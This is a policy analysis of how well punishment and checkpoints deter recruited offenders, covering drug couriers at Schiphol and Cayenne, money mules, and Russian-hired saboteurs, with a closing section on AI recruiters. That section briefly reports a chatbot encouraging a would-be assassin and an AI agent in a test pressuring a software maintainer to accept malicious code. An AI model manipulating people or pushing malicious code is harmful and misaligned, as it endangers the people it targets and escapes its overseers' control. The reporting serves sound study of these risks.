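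This is evidence against deterrence, and it agrees with the Florida finding that offending hardly fell when young people became old enough for adult court. An older American study by Levitt did find a large drop at that age. The committee gives more weight to the Florida study, partly because Levitt measured age in whole years, so some of the drop he found could come from young offenders already being in prison. The Florida researchers could look at the first days and weeks after a birthday.

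But the Danish reform is weaker evidence about children who work for gangs, because most juvenile offences are minor and nobody pays the child to commit them. A 14-year-old who steals from a shop on impulse may ignore a penalty that a boy with several days to consider a contract killing would take into account. But a few years in custody may not deter a boy who is willing to risk being shot. The study also could not show how recruiters respond, because few of the Danish offenders would have had a recruiter.

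Recruiters can also get around a lower age of criminal responsibility by using younger children. If 13-year-olds become punishable, a gang that chose 14-year-olds for their immunity can turn to 12-year-olds. This has limits, because younger children are less able to travel alone, handle a weapon or follow instructions. A child who is more likely to fail raises q in the formula, and the gang may have to send several before one succeeds. The law could therefore make hired violence more expensive and still lead gangs to recruit younger children.

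Punishing the person who hires the child does not create the same incentive. Since 2023, Swedish law has made it a crime in itself to involve a minor in criminal activity, which gives recruiters within reach of the police a reason to prefer adults. The law is much less of a threat to a recruiter who gives orders from abroad under a false name.

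## Controls that stop the act instead of punishing the person

Even when no court can reach a recruiter, the act he wants done has to happen somewhere. A courier flying cocaine to Europe, for example, has to carry it through an airport, where officers who search everyone can seize it without knowing who sent it. The search works even if the courier has never heard of the penalty, does not fear it or would be easy to replace.

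The Netherlands and later France tried this when their courts could no longer keep up with the number of couriers.

### More prison places at Schiphol

*Fighting Drug Trafficking With a Substance–Oriented Approach* (Jensema, 2010) describes how traffickers sent couriers to Schiphol airport in Amsterdam on direct flights from Suriname and the Dutch Caribbean islands, above all Curaçao. Officers arrested 1,303 couriers in 2001, about 5 per cent of an estimated flow of up to 500 a week. Even that was too many for the courts, so the public prosecutor asked customs to arrest only as many people as the courts and prisons could handle. Officers still had to let some couriers go.

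In January 2002 the Dutch government began to expand the whole system, adding 50 customs and border officers, 20 prosecutors and judges, a court at the airport and almost 1,300 prison places, nearly a tenth of the country's existing capacity. By December 2003 officers had arrested about 3,750 couriers and seized some 10,000 kilograms of cocaine. But the minister acknowledged in the Ministry of Justice's *Drugs controls Schiphol Airport* (2003), a letter to other European governments, that the plan had not sufficiently reduced the number of couriers arriving.

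An official crime analysis from 2003 estimated that 21,000 couriers a year were coming from Curaçao alone. The Ministerie van Justitie's *Drugssmokkel Schiphol* (2006), a letter to the Dutch parliament, quotes the analysis as finding that extra cells, more investigators and relief for the courts had generally not measurably reduced the number of couriers.

Court capacity limited the chance of capture. According to Jensema, the minister told parliament that the system could take at most 200 new couriers a month. That is 2,400 a year, or 11 per cent of the estimated flow from Curaçao. As long as officers had to prosecute everyone they caught, they could not catch many more than that. Traffickers exploited this by putting dozens of couriers on the same flight. Once officers had caught a few, they were busy with paperwork while the others walked through. By some estimates, at least 80 per cent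 of the drugs arrived.

The plan's failure does not prove that couriers were indifferent to prison. Small couriers on Curaçao earned about €500 per 100 grams in 2002, so someone carrying 1.2 kilograms, the average load at Schiphol, could expect about €6,000. For that sum, and with a chance of arrest of around one in ten, even someone who dreaded prison might have taken the job.

### Taking the drugs and letting the courier go

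In February 2002 three judges from the Dutch Antilles suggested confiscating all the drugs and sending most of the couriers home. The government eventually adopted the idea. On 11 December 2003 officers at Schiphol began checking every passenger on every flight from Curaçao. Over the next few months they added flights from the other Dutch islands, Venezuela and Suriname.

A dog sniffed the passengers as they left the plane. Customs officers briefly interviewed each of them, using a list of 21 warning signs, such as vague travel plans or a ticket bought with cash. Anyone suspected of having swallowed drugs could agree to a body scan or stay in custody until they had passed three clean stools, which usually took three days. Officers also searched the luggage, cargo and plane.

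Authorities confiscated the cocaine of first offenders carrying less than three kilograms but did not prosecute them. Airlines refused to carry these offenders while they were on a blacklist, which lasted up to three years. They received an official document that they could show the people who had hired them to explain why the cocaine was gone.

The Ministerie van Justitie's *Drugssmokkel Schiphol* (2004) reports that officers checked 234 planes in the first eleven weeks. They found about ten couriers per flight in the first week, five in the second and third, and one in the fourth and fifth, after which the number rose slightly. Only 127 couriers received a summons. The 2006 letter gives monthly averages for later years.

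| Period | Couriers caught per month on fully checked flights | First offenders exempt from prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 290 | Those with less than 3 kg |
| 2005 | 175 | Those with less than 3 kg, then less than 1.5 kg from July |
| January to July 2006 | 80 | None |

The number of couriers fell by 40 per cent between 2004 and 2005, while officers were letting most of those they caught go. Couriers who went to prison also served less time than before. From 2003 the local court gave 20 to 25 months for three to four kilograms, below the 30 to 36 in the national guidelines. The fall in 2006 is harder to interpret, because by then prosecutors were charging everyone again.

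Officers cannot count the couriers they miss, so some of the fall in the number caught could mean that couriers were hiding drugs better. The share of caught couriers who had swallowed their drugs or hidden them inside their bodies rose from 39 per cent in 2002 to 71 per cent between January 2004 and April 2006. Jensema cites an Amsterdam hospital protocol that warns of false negatives in 17 to 19 per cent of X-rays. Misses on that scale could not explain a fall of nearly three quarters between 2004 and 2006, which means far fewer couriers must have been trying.

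The switch to swallowing cocaine put couriers in more danger, because each ball holds about eight grams and one or two grams can kill. The minister suspected that the exemption for small amounts had also encouraged people to swallow drugs.

He attributed the success to traffickers and couriers knowing that the checks would always take place. Dutch justice officials recalled an extra early-morning flight from Curaçao in December 2005, on which couriers had apparently expected lighter controls. The plane was fully booked, but dozens of passengers did not board and it left half empty. The near certainty of losing the cocaine was at least part of what deterred them.

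Some couriers kept trying because they had more to fear from the trafficker than from customs. According to the 2004 letter, many had committed to delivering the drugs. If they backed out, they owed the organiser money, and he might use violence to collect it.

The Ministry of Justice put the expansion's annual budget at about €90 million in 2003. Jensema reports about €85 million for each of the first two years, €40 million for 2005 and €21 million for 2006. She takes these figures from a government document of December 2003, so the last two must be forecasts. Most of the money probably went to prison places. At the minister's estimate of €150 a day per prisoner, including investigation and trial, filling 1,300 places would cost €71 million a year.

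### Which airport did the work?

Since April 2002, officers at Hato, Curaçao's airport, had been stopping couriers before they boarded. By June 2003 they had refused 7,457 passengers, and about 8,000 more people than usual had not shown up for their flights. Jensema cites a confidential study by VU Amsterdam and a consultancy, which concluded that these checks were the main reason for the fall in couriers from the Antilles.

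The number of people stopped at each airport supports that view. In early 2004 officers at Hato were still refusing an average of 119 passengers a week, while the new checks at Schiphol caught fewer than half as many couriers. The Dutch and Antillean governments set up joint teams at the Antillean airports in July 2005. By the summer of 2006 officers were catching about 18 couriers a week on all the fully checked flights, only about four of them on flights from the Antilles.

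Checks at Hato had been running for 20 months when universal checks began at Schiphol, yet officers at Schiphol still found ten couriers per flight in the first week. Within a month they were finding one per flight. The timing suggests that the checks on arrival added a good deal, though exactly how much is unknown because passengers from Curaçao went through both. Whichever checks contributed more, the decline followed searches, and the earlier expansion of prisons had not produced one.

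### Cayenne

The Dutch checks may have pushed some drug smuggling from Suriname into neighbouring French Guiana. In a report, the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, calls French Guiana a victim of the "balloon effect", in which suppressing drug trafficking in one place increases it in another. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, cited the checks in Amsterdam and asked whether the government would introduce similar ones in Cayenne, French Guiana's capital.

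Perrin, Blanc and colleagues (2025), in *Le Plateau des Guyanes*, report that a single flight from Cayenne to Paris could carry as many as 30 mules. About 20 per cent of the cocaine consumed in mainland France came from French Guiana. As in Amsterdam, the courts were overloaded, and the French government believes traffickers did this deliberately.

Since October 2022, officers at Cayenne airport have checked every passenger before departure. If they strongly suspect someone of carrying drugs, the prefect, the French state's representative in the territory, can ban that person from boarding for five days, roughly the time swallowed capsules take to leave the body. The ban does not require a conviction or the discovery of any drugs.

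In the year before the 100% checks at Cayenne airport, the authorities arrested 359 mules coming from French Guiana, and afterwards they arrested 156. The amount of drugs seized fell from 588 to 381 kilograms. The government reported these results in April 2025 in its reply to Rimane's parliamentary question, *Opération 100 % des contrôles à l'aéroport de Cayenne*, citing Bas and Lurel (2025), *L'action de l'État outre-mer*, for the number of arrests.

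The fall in arrests exaggerates the success if officers were turning away people they would previously have arrested. A trafficker also loses less from a boarding ban than from a search at Schiphol. If officers turn away a courier who has swallowed a kilogram of cocaine, the trafficker loses time and perhaps the ticket, but he can recover the drugs and try again. The average seizure per arrested mule rose from 1.6 to 2.4 kilograms, so the weight of drugs seized fell much less than the number of arrests.

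Later figures are better evidence that fewer couriers were trying. The prefect issued 9,700 boarding bans in 2023 and 4,193 in 2024, and passenger no-shows fell from 10,770 to 6,831. But the government also says that officers had become more selective, which would reduce bans even if just as many couriers came to the airport. Perrin and colleagues report that the number of seizures fell to a twentieth between 2022 and 2025, a far steeper fall than the one in arrests, but they do not give the underlying counts.

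French officials continued to punish smugglers. Police in French Guiana took 731 people into custody for drug trafficking in 2024, 43 per cent more than two years earlier. Waterkant's *Vrouw in Frans-Guyana aangehouden met bijkans 1,5 kilo cocaïne aan buikband* (2026) describes a woman caught in September with 1,445 grams of cocaine strapped to her body. A court sent her to prison for 24 months. Because Cayenne shows only what searches can add to prosecution, Schiphol is the better test of whether searches can work without it.

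### Where the cocaine went

The French government says the checks ended Nigerian and Baltic trafficking networks in French Guiana in 2023 but also pushed trafficking towards the French Antilles and other South American airports. Seizures of cocaine from travellers arriving from the Antilles rose by 81 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent in the first ten months of 2024. France extended the checks to Martinique and Guadeloupe. The government says this reduced trafficking there but shifted it to flights between Brazil and Paris.

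Dutch controls may also have shifted trafficking to other routes. Jensema reports that by 2005 officers at Heathrow were seizing more cocaine from flights from Accra, Ghana, than from flights from any other city. In December 2006 Dutch officers arrested 32 couriers on a single flight from Casablanca. The minister thought it plausible that measures at Schiphol and the port of Rotterdam had contributed to the growing problems at other European airports and ports, though traffickers may have started using some of these routes for other reasons.

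Jensema concludes that the checks had no significant effect on the availability, price or purity of cocaine in the Netherlands, although two changes between 2003 and 2006 could point to a shortage. The lower street price rose from €25 to €45 a gram, while the upper price stayed at about €50. The share of samples cut with phenacetin, a former painkiller, rose from 16 to 45 per cent. Air couriers were probably too small a part of the trade for the checks to affect supply much. Officers seized about 7.5 tonnes from them in just over two years, and one cargo ship can carry several tonnes.

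France-Guyane's *« Choc capacitaire » face à la cocaïne* (2026) reports that French customs' cocaine seizures continued to rise, by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that the government announced a customs plan worth €419 million. Better searching may explain part of the rise. Under the plan, officers also search beyond the airport. On 14 August, they used a mobile scanner for the first time to check vehicles on a road in French Guiana, according to Douane's *Narcotrafic* (2026), a French customs press release.

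Displacement can also bring couriers to an airport. On Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, officers arrested 52 mules in 2025, up from 25 in 2024. Imaz Press' *Trafic de stupéfiants* (2026) reports that officials attributed the rise to traffickers switching from express post to mules. A senior customs officer said that his staff could not check every passenger and seized only a tiny share of the drugs.

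### The cost to innocent travellers

Universal checks affect everyone who travels, whereas prison is mostly limited to people convicted by a court. Between January 2004 and April 2006, officers at Schiphol suspected 6,550 passengers of having swallowed drugs. Of these, 2,176 were innocent, or about one for every two planes. Many must have spent days in a cell, using a toilet under supervision, before they received a letter of apology.

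The Dutch ombudsman objected strongly to how officers treated these people. Customs had also searched inside the bodies of nearly 100 passengers, and in 2007 the country's highest court ruled that customs had no power to do so. That year the authorities installed a scanner at Schiphol so that innocent suspects could clear themselves sooner.

Innocent people who receive a boarding ban at Cayenne may never get the chance to clear themselves. Davy Rimane, who represents French Guiana in parliament, complained that innocent passengers had missed flights and that many found the questioning humiliating and discriminatory. The government replied that the checks cannot discriminate, because officers check everybody. But officers decide whom to question further based on how someone booked, what luggage they have, whether they can afford the trip and how they behave. These criteria can easily single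 out poor people or those who travel at short notice.

By April 2025, passengers had brought 30 urgent court challenges against boarding bans in French Guiana, and the prefecture had lost 16. It won all six ordinary cases that courts had decided. People with strong cases were the most likely to sue, so the urgent cases don't show that more than half of all bans were wrong. The small number of challenges doesn't show that nearly all the bans were right either, because a passenger who has missed a flight may lack the money or time to go to court, and a ban lasts only five days.

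The prefect issued about 14,500 bans from the start of 2023 to April 2025. If officers at Cayenne were wrong as often as those at Schiphol, who misjudged a third of their suspects, nearly 5,000 of these bans stopped an innocent person. The true figure could be much higher or lower. Offering every suspect a quick scan would help measure it and let innocent passengers catch their flights.

### Blocking the payment

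A bank can treat a money mule much as Dutch customs treated a courier. If it stops the pensioner's transfer before the student can pass the money on, she keeps her savings and the gang gets nothing, even if nobody prosecutes the student. Closing his account then keeps him from doing it again, much as the blacklist kept a courier off the plane.

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that in 2024 its members blocked £1.45 billion in payments that criminals attempted without the customer's permission. Criminals still took about £720 million this way. If the blocked and successful payments were of similar size, the banks stopped two attempts in three. A thief would then need three attempts on average for each success, which triples what he spends per success. The banks produce these figures themselves, and a thief who is blocked repeatedly adds to the reported total each time.

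The fraud against the pensioner, a kind that cost British victims about £450 million in 2024, is harder to stop because she orders the transfer herself. Her bank sees a properly logged-in customer making a payment. The student's bank has another chance to stop the fraud if it notices that a large sum has arrived from a stranger and is about to leave again, but with instant payments it may have only minutes to act.

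A gang can respond to blocked transfers by opening more accounts or by sending someone to collect cash from the victim's home, as the gang that hired the Latvian pensioner did.

Closing accounts also harms people who did nothing wrong or did not understand what they were doing. Someone without an account may struggle to receive wages or pay rent. He also cannot prove his innocence in an hour, as a courier can by agreeing to a scan. A bank can prevent the same loss with much less harm by delaying a suspicious transfer while it phones both customers.

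### Why a checkpoint is needed

Searching couriers and blocking transfers both stop the act before the recruiter gets what he wants. A replacement courier faces the same search, so the recruiter needs a new load of cocaine as well as a new recruit for each attempt. The authorities also do not have to establish what the courier knew. In August 2026, France-Guyane's *100 % contrôle* (2026) reported that officers at Cayenne had arrested two minors who were about to fly to mainland France. A court may treat a minor more leniently than an adult, but a search is equally likely to find the drugs whichever of them is carrying them.

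These controls work only if the recruiter has no cheap way around them. Suppose getting a kilogram of cocaine to Paris costs a trafficker €5,000 through Cayenne or €7,000 through Brazil. If universal checks raise the cost at Cayenne to €50,000, he switches to Brazil and pays only €2,000 more, so the checks barely affect his business even though they nearly close the Cayenne route. To do more, the authorities must also check the Brazilian flights, and then whichever route is the next cheapest.

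The checkpoint must also be able to recognise the act. A dog or scanner can find cocaine, and a bank can see that money is moving through an account unusually fast. But searching travellers would not reveal which of them intend to commit a crime later.

Recruiters can also try to bribe the people who run the checks or who work beyond them. In February 2004, two months after the universal checks began, Dutch police arrested eleven employees of the airline KLM at Schiphol. They seized about 225 kilograms of cocaine during the investigation, nearly as much as 190 average couriers would carry. Guyane La 1ère's *Enquête pour trafic de cocaïne* reports that five people, including a police officer and a reservist, were detained in 2026 during an investigation into cocaine passing through Cayenne airport. An insider is harder to replace than a courier, so arresting an insider may harm a trafficker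 more.

Many crimes have no comparable point at which to intervene. A website that advertises odd jobs could screen the tasks an AI posts there, but this would work only if the AI had no other way to reach people. Someone who agrees to burn down a warehouse in his own city can buy petrol at any filling station and walk to the warehouse without being checked.

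## Saboteurs hired online by a recruiter abroad

Late on 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary organisation that had taken on intelligence work for the state, had ordered the attack through anonymous accounts on the messaging app Telegram. The arsonists were disposable agents, people a foreign intelligence service hires online for one or a few acts of sabotage or spying.

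This kind of hiring is the closest existing parallel to an AI that recruits people. The recruiter works remotely under a false name, European police cannot arrest him, and he has little reason to care what happens to the recruit.

### Who takes the work

Western governments expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers between February 2022 and October 2024, according to *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The expulsions left Russia with fewer professionals abroad, which made recruits hired online more useful to it. In *Russian Sabotage in the Gig-Economy Era*, Richterova, Grossfeld and colleagues compare the system that has developed since to the market for casual online work.

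The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of physical attacks and plots in Europe that they can confidently link to Russia. The first version, from September 2025, had 110 incidents and 131 perpetrators, according to ČT24's *Od roku 2022 bylo v Evropě přes sto sabotáží*. By February 2026, the dataset had 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators, according to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026).

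About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. The largest group came from the diaspora of former Soviet states, especially Ukrainians who had fled the war, and many of them were unemployed, in debt or in manual jobs. A quarter of all perpetrators had a criminal record, and eleven were under 18. About half lived outside the country they attacked, travelled there for the job and left immediately afterwards.

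Recruiters found these people through messaging apps, social media, job sites, prisons and mutual friends. They often started a recruit on a small task for very little money, then offered more for a more serious one.

The pay is low for the risk. ČT24 reports pay from €7 for graffiti to thousands of euros for attacks on infrastructure. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which draws on an expert workshop in Warsaw in November 2025, mentions $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for a murder. Most of the people who travelled to their target received only a few hundred euros.

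Suppose a year in prison is as bad for a man as losing €12,000, and the job could get him five years. A fee of €300 covers the expected punishment only if he thinks his chance of conviction is 1 in 200 or less. People who accept such fees must either think they will almost certainly get away with it or not realise how serious the job is. Many have been misled about the job. Radio Svoboda's *С 2022 года Кремль провёл в Европе больше 150 гибридных атак* reports from the same dataset that only 58 per cent of the perpetrators knew who was really directing them.

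### The London warehouse fire

The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) show how an order from Russia reached the men who carried out the arson. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, had joined a Wagner chat group in June 2023. Two anonymous accounts offered him money for "missions". Earl offered the warehouse job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London, who passed it to his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver, whom the jury later cleared of knowing about the plan.

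Rose splashed petrol around the outside of the warehouse and lit it while Mensah streamed the scene live to Earl. A lorry driver who had been in his cab nearby tried to put the fire out. The nearest flats were five metres from the warehouse wall, and it took sixty firefighters to deal with the blaze. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to about £1.3 million.

Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000. Reeves said he was to get £8,000 himself. But Wagner thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency, and LBC reports that the men he and Reeves sent never got the money they were promised.

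The accounts then pointed Earl to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, both owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman who criticises President Putin. Earl had someone film the premises. He and Reeves discussed burning them down or blowing them up, and kidnapping Chichvarkin so that he could face prison in Russia. Reeves, who by then knew that the work was for Wagner, approached Mensah again. Earl tried to recruit Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from him. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and the other five by August.

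In October 2025 the judge imposed the following terms.

| Offender | What he did | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Earl | Arranged the fire, planned the Mayfair attacks | 17 years, including 2 for cocaine |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah, agreed to take money from a foreign intelligence service | 12 years |
| Mensah | Recruited Rose and Asmena, filmed the fire | 9 years |
| Rose | Lit the fire | 8 years 10 months, including 10 months for carrying a knife |
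| Asmena | Found the driver, went along in the car | 7 years |
| Evans | Knew of the plans and did not report them | 9 years, including 3 for cocaine |

Earl's full sentence was 23 years, which includes six years under supervision after his release. The five men involved in the fire were sentenced to a total of almost 54 years in custody. If Earl told the truth about his fee, the fire cost Wagner €5,000.

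The judge said deterrence was one of her main aims and wanted the sentences to send "a clear and unequivocal signal" to other potential recruits. The men's messages suggest how such a signal might work. Reeves told a friend that the jobs on offer could get people prosecuted for terrorism. Evans was willing to arrange the Mayfair attack for £25,000 if nobody got hurt, because otherwise it would be "terror" level serious, and he asked whether a fire would do instead of an explosion. Evans therefore considered how serious the crime would be and looked for a less serious version, much as a smuggler who owns his drugs might carry less. He may also not have wanted to hurt anyone.

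Neither man turned the work down, though both later claimed they had only been stringing Earl along for money. The case doesn't show how many others Earl approached who were too frightened to answer. But he asked Evans to put him in touch with the IRA or an organised crime family, which suggests he was short of people for the harder job.

The law also failed to make Evans talk. He admitted at trial that after reading of Earl's arrest he realised his phone could help the police, but he got rid of it. In Britain, people who fail to report what they know about terrorism face up to ten years in prison. That gives them a reason to call the police at once, but by the time Evans read of the arrest he had kept quiet for weeks and had reason to fear being prosecuted himself.

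### Tougher laws in Poland and Britain

Poland amended its espionage law in 2023 and set a minimum of eight years in prison for some offences. Supporters defended the change as a deterrent. Britain passed its National Security Act the same year.

Supporters of such laws can argue that Europe has hardly tried deterrence. RUSI notes that prosecutors often charge a recruit only with the visible offence, such as minor arson, and not with his part in a foreign campaign. It concludes that the resulting penalties are too small to deter. That is plausible for someone who expects a fine for spraying graffiti, but RUSI offers no evidence that recruits turn down work where the penalties are heavier.

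In Poland's best-known case, the sentences were well below the new eight-year minimum. *The Legal Counteroffensive to Russia's Hybrid War* (Rondeaux, 2025) describes two Russians who put up hundreds of Wagner recruitment stickers in Warsaw and Krakow and carried out reconnaissance. A Krakow court gave them five and a half years each in February 2025. Police had arrested them in August 2023, so they had probably acted too early for the new minimum to apply. It also may not have covered what they did.

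The British Act created offences such as sabotage for a foreign power, accepting benefits from a foreign intelligence service, and preparing violence on a foreign power's behalf, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Many of these offences depend on the "foreign power condition". A person meets it if he acts for a foreign power and knows it, or "ought reasonably to know" it from other facts he knows. A recruit who suspects Russia is behind an offer therefore gains no defence by choosing not to ask.

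Prosecutors accepted that Reeves and the three men he helped recruit had not known of Russia's involvement before the fire. The judge still treated their arson as connected to terrorism, under an older provision that does not mention knowledge. She compared them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without asking what is in it. If it turns out to hold medicine for someone gravely ill, his crime is more serious than he thought, and he took that risk when he accepted the job. Because the men had not known, she increased their sentences only moderately.

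Her reasoning may be fair, but the extra time could not have deterred Mensah and his friends, just as extra years do not deter a courier who does not know the weight of her load. If the rule became widely known, it might make people warier of any anonymous offer, since even a simple job could bring a terrorist's sentence. But these men already knew they were setting fire to a building at night, and aggravated arson alone carries up to life in prison.

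### Why the number of attacks cannot settle the matter

RUSI reports that CSIS counted two cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though CSIS itself gives three for 2022. The most recent figures are in a paper that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published in November 2026. According to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*, the IISS found that sabotage rose by 16 per cent in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks doubled from seven to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11.

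Attacks nearly tripled in the year after Poland and Britain passed their laws, and arson doubled in a year that began with the London sentences. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Russia Escalates Attacks on Europe* puts the latest rise at 14 per cent, says European police also made more arrests, and concludes that deterrence is failing.

Deterrence may be failing, but these numbers can't show it. Successful investigations increase the count, because many incidents become public only after detectives finish investigating them. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in February 2026, 29 were old ones that had just come to light. Twenty dated from 2024, for which the first dataset had listed only 64. Many cases may never enter the dataset. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, though The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe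 Since 2022* (2026) notes that these include repeated sightings of unidentified drones.

The totals also depend on what researchers count. ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025) maps 190 events since 2022, including many that nobody has directly attributed to Russia. About half of the attacks in the CSIS database involved electronic jamming, migrants sent across borders, or blunt and sharp instruments such as anchors dragged across undersea cables. A long sentence for an arsonist in London gives a ship's captain in the Baltic no reason to stop damaging cables.

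Whether the trend is up or down can depend on which incidents are counted. The latest IISS figures include 14 arson attacks, which made up 16 per cent of all recorded incidents. The seven in the previous year made up 7 per cent. These percentages imply that the total fell from about 100 to about 90 while sabotage rose, which fits the IISS's remark that Russia's overall intelligence activity in Europe has declined.

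The number of attacks depends above all on how many the recruiter orders. CSIS thinks Russia escalated in response to Western aid for Ukraine, and because it had suffered so little for earlier attacks. RFE/RL reports that attacks slowed in the first half of 2025, before the London sentences, for unclear reasons. If recruiters made 1,000 offers in one year and ten people accepted, then made 10,000 the next year and 50 accepted, attacks would rise fivefold even though the share of people who accepted had halved.

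Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem. Poland has a stricter law and has still had 31 of the incidents in the ICCT dataset, more than any other country, but it is also a main supply route to Ukraine.

A better test would track how much recruiters offer to pay. Some of the experts at the Warsaw workshop had contacted recruiters while posing as volunteers and received lists of tasks to choose from. If researchers did this regularly and recorded the pay offered for each task, they could see whether recruiters had to pay more after a court imposed a long sentence and the press reported it. The existing figures on pay mix different jobs and countries. According to one participant, Ukrainians often get about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe are offered.

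### What arrests cost the recruiter

Relying on amateurs has hurt Russia's operations. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that using proxies makes them less professional and, because proxies lack diplomatic immunity, easier to disrupt. In September 2024 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, used two pairs of recruits against a Lithuanian company that makes equipment for Ukraine. The second pair, who had travelled from Spain, failed to set the equipment alight. In London, Rose dropped a large knife at the scene, and security cameras filmed him and Mensah during the sabotage.

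But most of this damage comes from expelling professional officers, not from imprisoning amateurs. And a recruiter who pays only for results loses little when amateurs fail. Earl told Evans that he would get at most a quarter of the fee unless the Mayfair building burned down completely. The teenager who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 received a used car, but not the €10,000 he had been promised.

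A failed attack can even be worth having. The experts at the Warsaw workshop stressed that unsuccessful attempts still frighten the public, occupy the police and show how quickly the authorities respond. The earlier formula for the cost of a completed act assumed that failure gains the recruiter nothing. If a failed attempt is worth w to him and a successful one V, an attempt that costs c, with a chance q of being stopped, pays off when

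(1 − q)V + qw > c

If w is greater than c, this holds even when the police stop every attempt. A recruiter who spends €500 on a plot and values the resulting alarm at €1,000 still profits, even if every recruit goes to prison. Governments can reduce w by not exaggerating a foiled attack, but they also need to tell the public about the danger.

An arrest harms the recruiter more if it prevents something he badly wanted. The judge thought Earl would very probably have gone ahead with the Mayfair attacks if he had remained free. Those plans failed because the police acted within three weeks, and the length of his sentence, which came 18 months later, made no difference.

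Arrests can also reveal how a hidden recruiter works. In Krakow, prosecutors used the two Russians' communications to identify their handler in Moscow, and linked them to organisations backed by a wealthy Russian nationalist. The prosecutors also found that the handlers had spent at least $24,000 on several operations. In another case, blockchain analysts found that three saboteurs in Europe had each received about $1,000 from the same cryptocurrency wallet, and traced the money to what was probably a broker in Ukraine. RUSI suggests that investigators who watch such a wallet might be able to spot new saboteurs as the broker pays them. Investigators usually learn about a wallet only after an arrest, so even a recruit who has never met his handler may have useful evidence on his phone.

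This evidence helps the police find other recruits and the people who pay them, but it seldom leads to the recruiter's arrest. The two men in Krakow had closer ties to Russia than most disposable agents and so had more to reveal. The judge in the London case observed that no Russian was at risk of capture. Investigators have also had trouble tracing payments to their source. When a Canadian teenager received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland, the money came from a pool shared by thousands of users, which hid the original sender.

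Singapore and Italy have rewarded cooperation. A fixed minimum sentence makes this harder unless judges can go below it for a recruit who hands over his messages and explains who paid him.

Rondeaux argues that prosecutions of this kind can expose Russian networks but do not deter Russia, which accepts occasional convictions as part of its operations and puts more intermediaries between itself and the recruit. The IISS also thinks arrests can disrupt networks but are unlikely to deter the services that direct them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. The IISS thinks the campaign has failed in its larger purpose, since European countries have kept supporting Ukraine and increased their defence budgets, but that failure is due more to European politics than to the courts.

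### Organisers and believers

ICCT found that roughly 90 per cent of the perpetrators had acted with at least one other person, and that friends often recruited each other. It also identified 26 people, or 15 per cent, with a clear pro-Kremlin stance. They were usually better paid, perhaps because they were prepared to carry out more ambitious attacks. One of them, a German-Russian named Dieter S., had fought for pro-Russian forces in eastern Ukraine and planned attacks on railways and military bases in Germany with two other men. A court sentenced him to six years in prison.

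ICCT places Earl's group among these believers, but the judge, who had read Earl's messages, found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and thought his approval of Russia's war might have been role play. The label fits the others even less, because they learned of the Russian connection only after the fire. This matters because believers are harder to deter.

Earl was harder to replace than the arsonists. He was looking for someone to burn a warehouse in the Czech Republic, was in contact with a man who claimed to be a British soldier, and had a drug dealer's network. His arrest interrupted several operations at once. The recruiter worked online, but the last steps depended on people who knew each other in London, so the police could trace those friendships back up the chain.

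But Wagner had other ways to find organisers. A Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers had published at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to contact one of the accounts that dealt with Earl. Ten days after the London fire, someone outside Earl's team set fire to a warehouse in Spain that belonged to one of the same companies. The sentencing remarks do not identify the arsonist.

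The Insider reports that the IISS now distinguishes unskilled recruits, still by far the largest group, from a growing number of semi-skilled ones who can carry out more complex attacks. If Russia has to train people or search for those with experience, it will lose more with each arrest. The attacks that succeed will also be more dangerous.

### Warning potential recruits

RUSI recommends campaigns that explain to recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers how recruitment works and what the penalties are, but it does not report any measured effect. Ukraine and Israel, whose citizens receive similar offers from Russian and Iranian services, have also run public warnings. A government could test such warnings by adapting the Dutch experiment that used fake advertisements for money mules.

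Some of the experts in Warsaw wanted the campaigns to warn that recruiters abandon people and often do not pay them. That warning may work better than the threat of prison on somebody who is sure he won't be caught. If a recruiter promises £20,000 but pays only one recruit in four, the job is worth £5,000 on average, before counting the risk of prison. Mensah, Rose and Asmena might have stayed at home if they had known they would get nothing.

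RUSI also suggests rewarding people who report an approach. If one person in a hundred did so, the police would receive ten reports about a recruiter who sent a thousand offers, each with an account name they could investigate before anyone began preparing an attack.

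## What changes when the recruiter is an AI

A limited search of the news in late 2026 found no case in which an AI had recruited people for a crime on its own account. Such a case may still exist, since someone hired online may never learn who or what hired him.

Several cases come close. In 2021 a young man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a chatbot had encouraged him. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced him but noted that he had wanted to kill before he talked to it. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, but people were directing the AI. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security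 Institute (AISI) says that in July 2026 an AI agent in an AISI test pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and the maintainer refused.

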